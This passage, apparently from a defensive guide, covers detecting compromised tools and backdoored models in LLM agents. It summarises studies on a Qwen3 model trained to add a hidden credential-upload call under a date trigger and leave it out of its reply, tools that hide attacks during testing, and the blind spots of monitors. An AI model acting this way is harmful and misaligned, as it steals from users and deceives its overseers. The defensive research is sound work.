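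*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives further reasons why exhaustive testing is impractical. A trigger can depend on a document the agent retrieves, the agent's permissions or what happened earlier in the conversation. The paper also warns that testing a model in a chat window does not show how it will behave inside an agent. Operators should therefore test the same combination of model, framework and tools they intend to use.

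A tool that misbehaves only on certain dates is especially hard to detect if it runs remotely. A tester can change the date on a local computer or in the text the model receives, but not the clock on a supplier's server, so the tester has to repeat the tests over time.

A tool may also detect that it is being tested. *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) draws this lesson from conventional malware, some of which checks for a test environment and hides its harmful behaviour if it finds one. Tests are more likely to trigger an attack if they come from ordinary accounts, use realistic data and continue at irregular times after the tool is approved.

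### Canaries

Canaries like those in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiments can reveal an attack even if the operator never guessed its trigger. The operator might leave a fake password in a folder the agent can read, then set an alarm for any attempt to use it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the password, so an alarm is strong evidence of theft.

Planting a canary takes little effort, but someone has to respond to the alarm and be able to trace it to its source. Using a different secret for each agent or folder shows where the stolen one came from. If several tools can read the same folder, the logs have to record which tool read it.

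A canary of this kind raises an alarm only when someone tries the false password, so it misses a thief who copies the password and stores it. An attack that looks only for one customer's records may never touch the canary, and an attack that alters a payment has no reason to. An untriggered canary is therefore weak evidence that a tool is safe.

### Checking each call as the agent makes it

A defender can check an agent's calls for the harmful act itself without knowing what condition triggers it. The best demonstration involves a poisoned model instead of a poisoned tool. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) showed how a publisher could release a useful open model with a hidden behaviour in its weights.

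Researchers fine-tuned two sizes of the open model Qwen3 on software-engineering conversations in which an agent runs commands. The trigger was the year stated in the system message, which contains the model's standing instructions. Before a chosen year, the model made only the tool call the user's request needed. From that year on, it added another call that would upload the user's credentials, and its reply described only the legitimate work.

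The researchers trained six poisoned models and tested each on the same 1,000 requests with and without the trigger. For each model size, they also trained a comparison model on only the clean conversations.

| Measure | Poisoned models | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tool call without the trigger | 88.0–89.7% | 87.5–87.7% |
| Hidden call with the trigger (attack success rate) | 99.6–99.9% | 0% |
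| Hidden call without the trigger (false-trigger rate) | 0–0.6% | 0% |
| Hidden calls made alongside the requested call | 95–97% | Not applicable |
| Triggered replies that mentioned the hidden call | 0% | Not applicable |

The fourth row, which the researchers call bundling, matters because a person is more likely to notice a malicious call that appears alone. The models had also learned not to mention the upload. When the researchers gave the original model the same upload and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies.

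Ordinary benchmarks did not detect any of this, because they average a model's behaviour over ordinary requests and the attack changed behaviour only under its trigger. Across 18 benchmarks, the larger poisoned models averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the original model. The smaller ones averaged about six points lower, but the researchers report that they scored about the same as their clean comparison models. Four benchmarks of safety and factual accuracy did not reliably distinguish poisoned models from clean ones either.

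The monitor that worked reads each call before it runs. It begins with a classifier of 66 million parameters, about one-sixtieth the size of the smaller Qwen3 model. The researchers trained it on 11,671 calls from a separate collection that did not include the hidden call. The classifier caught every instance of the hidden call, but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. The researchers therefore added a language model that reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justified the calls the classifier rated most dangerous.

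| Monitor | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Classifier and Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Classifier and gpt-5-nano | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| Classifier and Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

At these rates, an agent that makes 200 legitimate calls a day would trigger about 33 false alarms with the classifier alone and three or four with Qwen3.5-2B added, the combination the researchers recommend. The smallest judge cleared two hidden calls that the classifier had caught, so a weak judge can make detection worse.

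The delay would probably be shorter in normal use. The published rates imply that about a third of the 10,007 test calls were malicious, and all of those went to the judge. If almost every call were legitimate, the share sent to the judge would fall from 43% to about 16%, and the average delay to about 200 ms.

The monitor caught every malicious call, but they were all the same command in different conversations, so the test does not show how many other attacks it would catch. The test also covered only one trigger and one family of models. The calls came from the conversations used to train the poisoned models rather than from a trial on working agents. The command uploaded credentials, which is suspicious in almost any context and therefore easier to recognise than a payment to the wrong account.

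Pallakonda and colleagues found two other methods that worked, but both need the model's weights. When they greatly increased the randomness of the models' output, the poisoned models made the hidden call on 2–4% of untriggered requests, while the comparison models never did. The poisoned models' weights also differed more from the original model's than the comparison models' weights did. An operator can't use either method on code that runs on a supplier's server.

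### Tools that turn harmful on the final call

A malicious tool can behave well while the agent tries it out and cause harm only when the agent makes an important call. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such tools from 1,753 tasks in five existing collections. Each malicious tool causes harm only if the final call meets a hidden condition, such as a particular combination of settings with a safeguard switched off. A matched harmless case has the same interface and much the same task, but keeps the safeguard. The main results cover 1,970 cases, after review and repair.

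The VISTA-Guard defence makes three trial calls to a tool before the final one. They record the tool's normal response, check that its identifiers and data are consistent, and test it in a sandbox. A program counts warning signs in the responses and summarises the settings of the proposed final call. A language model fine-tuned for this task then uses the count and the summary to accept or reject the call.

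| Check | Malicious calls accepted | Harmless calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard with Mistral-7B | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| VISTA-Guard with five other models | 4.6–9.6% | 10.6–40.4% |
| VISTA-Guard on unfamiliar types of tool | 2.4% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 as a judge, without special training | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| ToolShield and GuardAgent, two existing defences | 100% | 0% |

The result for unfamiliar tools matters most to operators, because they will seldom have training examples that resemble the tool they suspect. The defence still stopped nearly all the malicious calls, but it rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. At that rate, an agent that made 200 important calls a day would have about 51 legitimate calls blocked.

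Fewer trial calls may not be enough. In a separate test with GPT-5.4 as the judge, it accepted everything after one or two trial calls. After three, it blocked 56% of malicious calls and rejected 29% of harmless ones. Trial calls also take time, and they can have side effects, so an operator can't safely use a live payment as one.

Both kinds of evidence contributed to the result. With Llama-3.1-8B, a version that considered only the final call's settings rejected 89.0% of harmless calls. Adding evidence from the trial calls reduced that to 18.8%.

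The benchmark may make detection easier than it would be in practice. Yan and colleagues describe a malicious case whose trial calls were suspiciously free of the small faults that honest tools show. In a simpler classifier, the length and number of a call's parameters accounted for 84% of total feature importance. That classifier performed badly, but VISTA-Guard may have learned similar artifacts of how the researchers built the cases. If a real malicious tool returned the same responses as an honest one during the trial calls, those calls would provide no warning.

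### Using a detector with another model

Other monitors look for unusual patterns across a whole session, such as long delays, repeated calls or large outputs. These patterns differ between models even when nothing is wrong. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) measured how much these differences affect detection, using 1,198 recorded sessions from agents running on six models. Half the sessions contained a simulated attack, through either poisoned examples in the agent's instructions or compromised tools.

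| Training data for the detector | Accuracy on the same model | Accuracy on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions from one model | 92.7% | 49.2% |
| Sessions from all six, without the model's name | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Sessions from all six, with the model's name | 90.6% | 90.6% |

Guessing would achieve 50%, so a detector trained on one model was useless on the others. Nearly all the improvement came from training on all six models. Telling the detector which model it was observing, which Sanna emphasises, raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. In the last two rows, the detector was trained on sessions from every model in the test, so the results don't show how it would perform on a seventh.

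Timing features varied the most between models. Some of this variation may come from the providers' computers and networks, so a detector could also fail after a provider moves the same model to different hardware. An operator should retest a behavioural detector after changing the model or its provider. Sanna recommends training on 200 sessions per model. Half of these sessions should contain attacks, which someone has to create.

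Even with an accuracy of about 90%, the detector would raise many false alarms. Sanna considers 10,000 sessions a day, of which 100 contain an attack. The detector would catch about 93 attacks and wrongly flag about 703 harmless sessions, so only about one alarm in nine would be real.

The attacks also had visible effects. Sanna checked that each attack session differed noticeably from normal on at least two of the 51 features the detector used. Such a detector might miss a tool that changes one account number without affecting the number, timing or size of the calls.

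### Access limits and logs

Access limits reduce the harm from an attack that passes every check. A tool that looks up invoices does not need access to the agent's email or permission to make payments. The operator can give the tool a separate read-only account, restrict the web addresses it can contact, and have other software enforce a daily payment limit. Each restriction can block legitimate work, and staff who are blocked too often may ask for broad permissions again.

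Some research systems, such as CaMeL and FIDES, label each tool's reply and block it from recipients that are not cleared for that label. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* notes that these systems base the label mainly on which tool replied and what the current call contained. But a local MCP server usually runs for a whole session and receives the inputs of every call, so it could keep private data from one call and include it in its reply to another that appears harmless. Running separate copies of the server for sensitive and ordinary work would reduce this risk but require more computing and administration.

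After someone discovers an attack, logs can help the operator find out what else the tool did. For each call, they should include the user, the time, the exact tool definition in the model's context, the full inputs and output, and any approval. Recording the definition lets an investigator search for every session that contained the hostile text, including sessions where the agent never called the poisoned tool.

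Full logs are worth stealing because they may contain passwords and customer records. The operator should keep them where neither the agent nor its tools can alter them, limit who can read them, and remove passwords where possible. The operator should also keep logs long enough to investigate problems that are reported late. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days and a supplier asks about a missing payment after 45, the company will no longer have the evidence.

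### Applying the procedure to the invoice tool

The invoice tool's code, on an outside firm's server, substitutes the attacker's bank account on invoices above €20,000.

| Step | Result for the invoice tool |
|---|---|
| Record who controls it | Identifies the firm to contact, but does not reveal the attack |
| Compare versions | Finds nothing, because only the remote code has changed |
| Run matched tasks | Catches it if a task includes a large invoice and the tester knows the correct account |
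| Vary the conditions | Catches it if the amounts go above €20,000 and the attack is active for the test account |
| Plant canaries | Finds nothing, because the tool steals no secret |
| Check each call | Probably allows the payment, because the user asked for it and its format is correct |
| Limit access | Stops it if the agent can pay only verified accounts |
| Keep logs | Show every false account the tool returned, once someone knows to look |

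Varied tests offer the best chance of catching the attack before the company pays anyone. The tool takes an invoice number, not an amount, and most random numbers would match no invoice, so the tester has to put suitable invoices into the system first. Because the tester does not know the threshold, these invoices should range from a few euros to the largest amount the company might pay. One invoice above €20,000 is enough to expose the false account, provided the tester compares that account with the company's own records.

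The same test would find nothing if the attacker waited until the trial was over or targeted a different customer. The monitor from *SilentCall* would probably not help either, since its judge checks whether the user's request justifies a call. The user asked the agent to pay the invoice, and nothing in the conversation shows that the account is wrong.

The company therefore needs to check the account independently. It can keep a list of accounts that its suppliers have confirmed, and have the payment software hold any payment to an account that does not match. This check works whatever the amount, date or customer, because it detects the attack's effect rather than its trigger. The language model should not make the comparison or be able to override it.

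Staff would need to act only for new suppliers and changed accounts. They should confirm those accounts using contact details from a contract or an earlier verified payment, because a poisoned tool could supply a false phone number along with a false account. For the same reason, the company can't build its list from the tool's answers. The account check would miss a tool that returned the right account but an inflated amount, so the payment software should also compare the amount with the purchase order.
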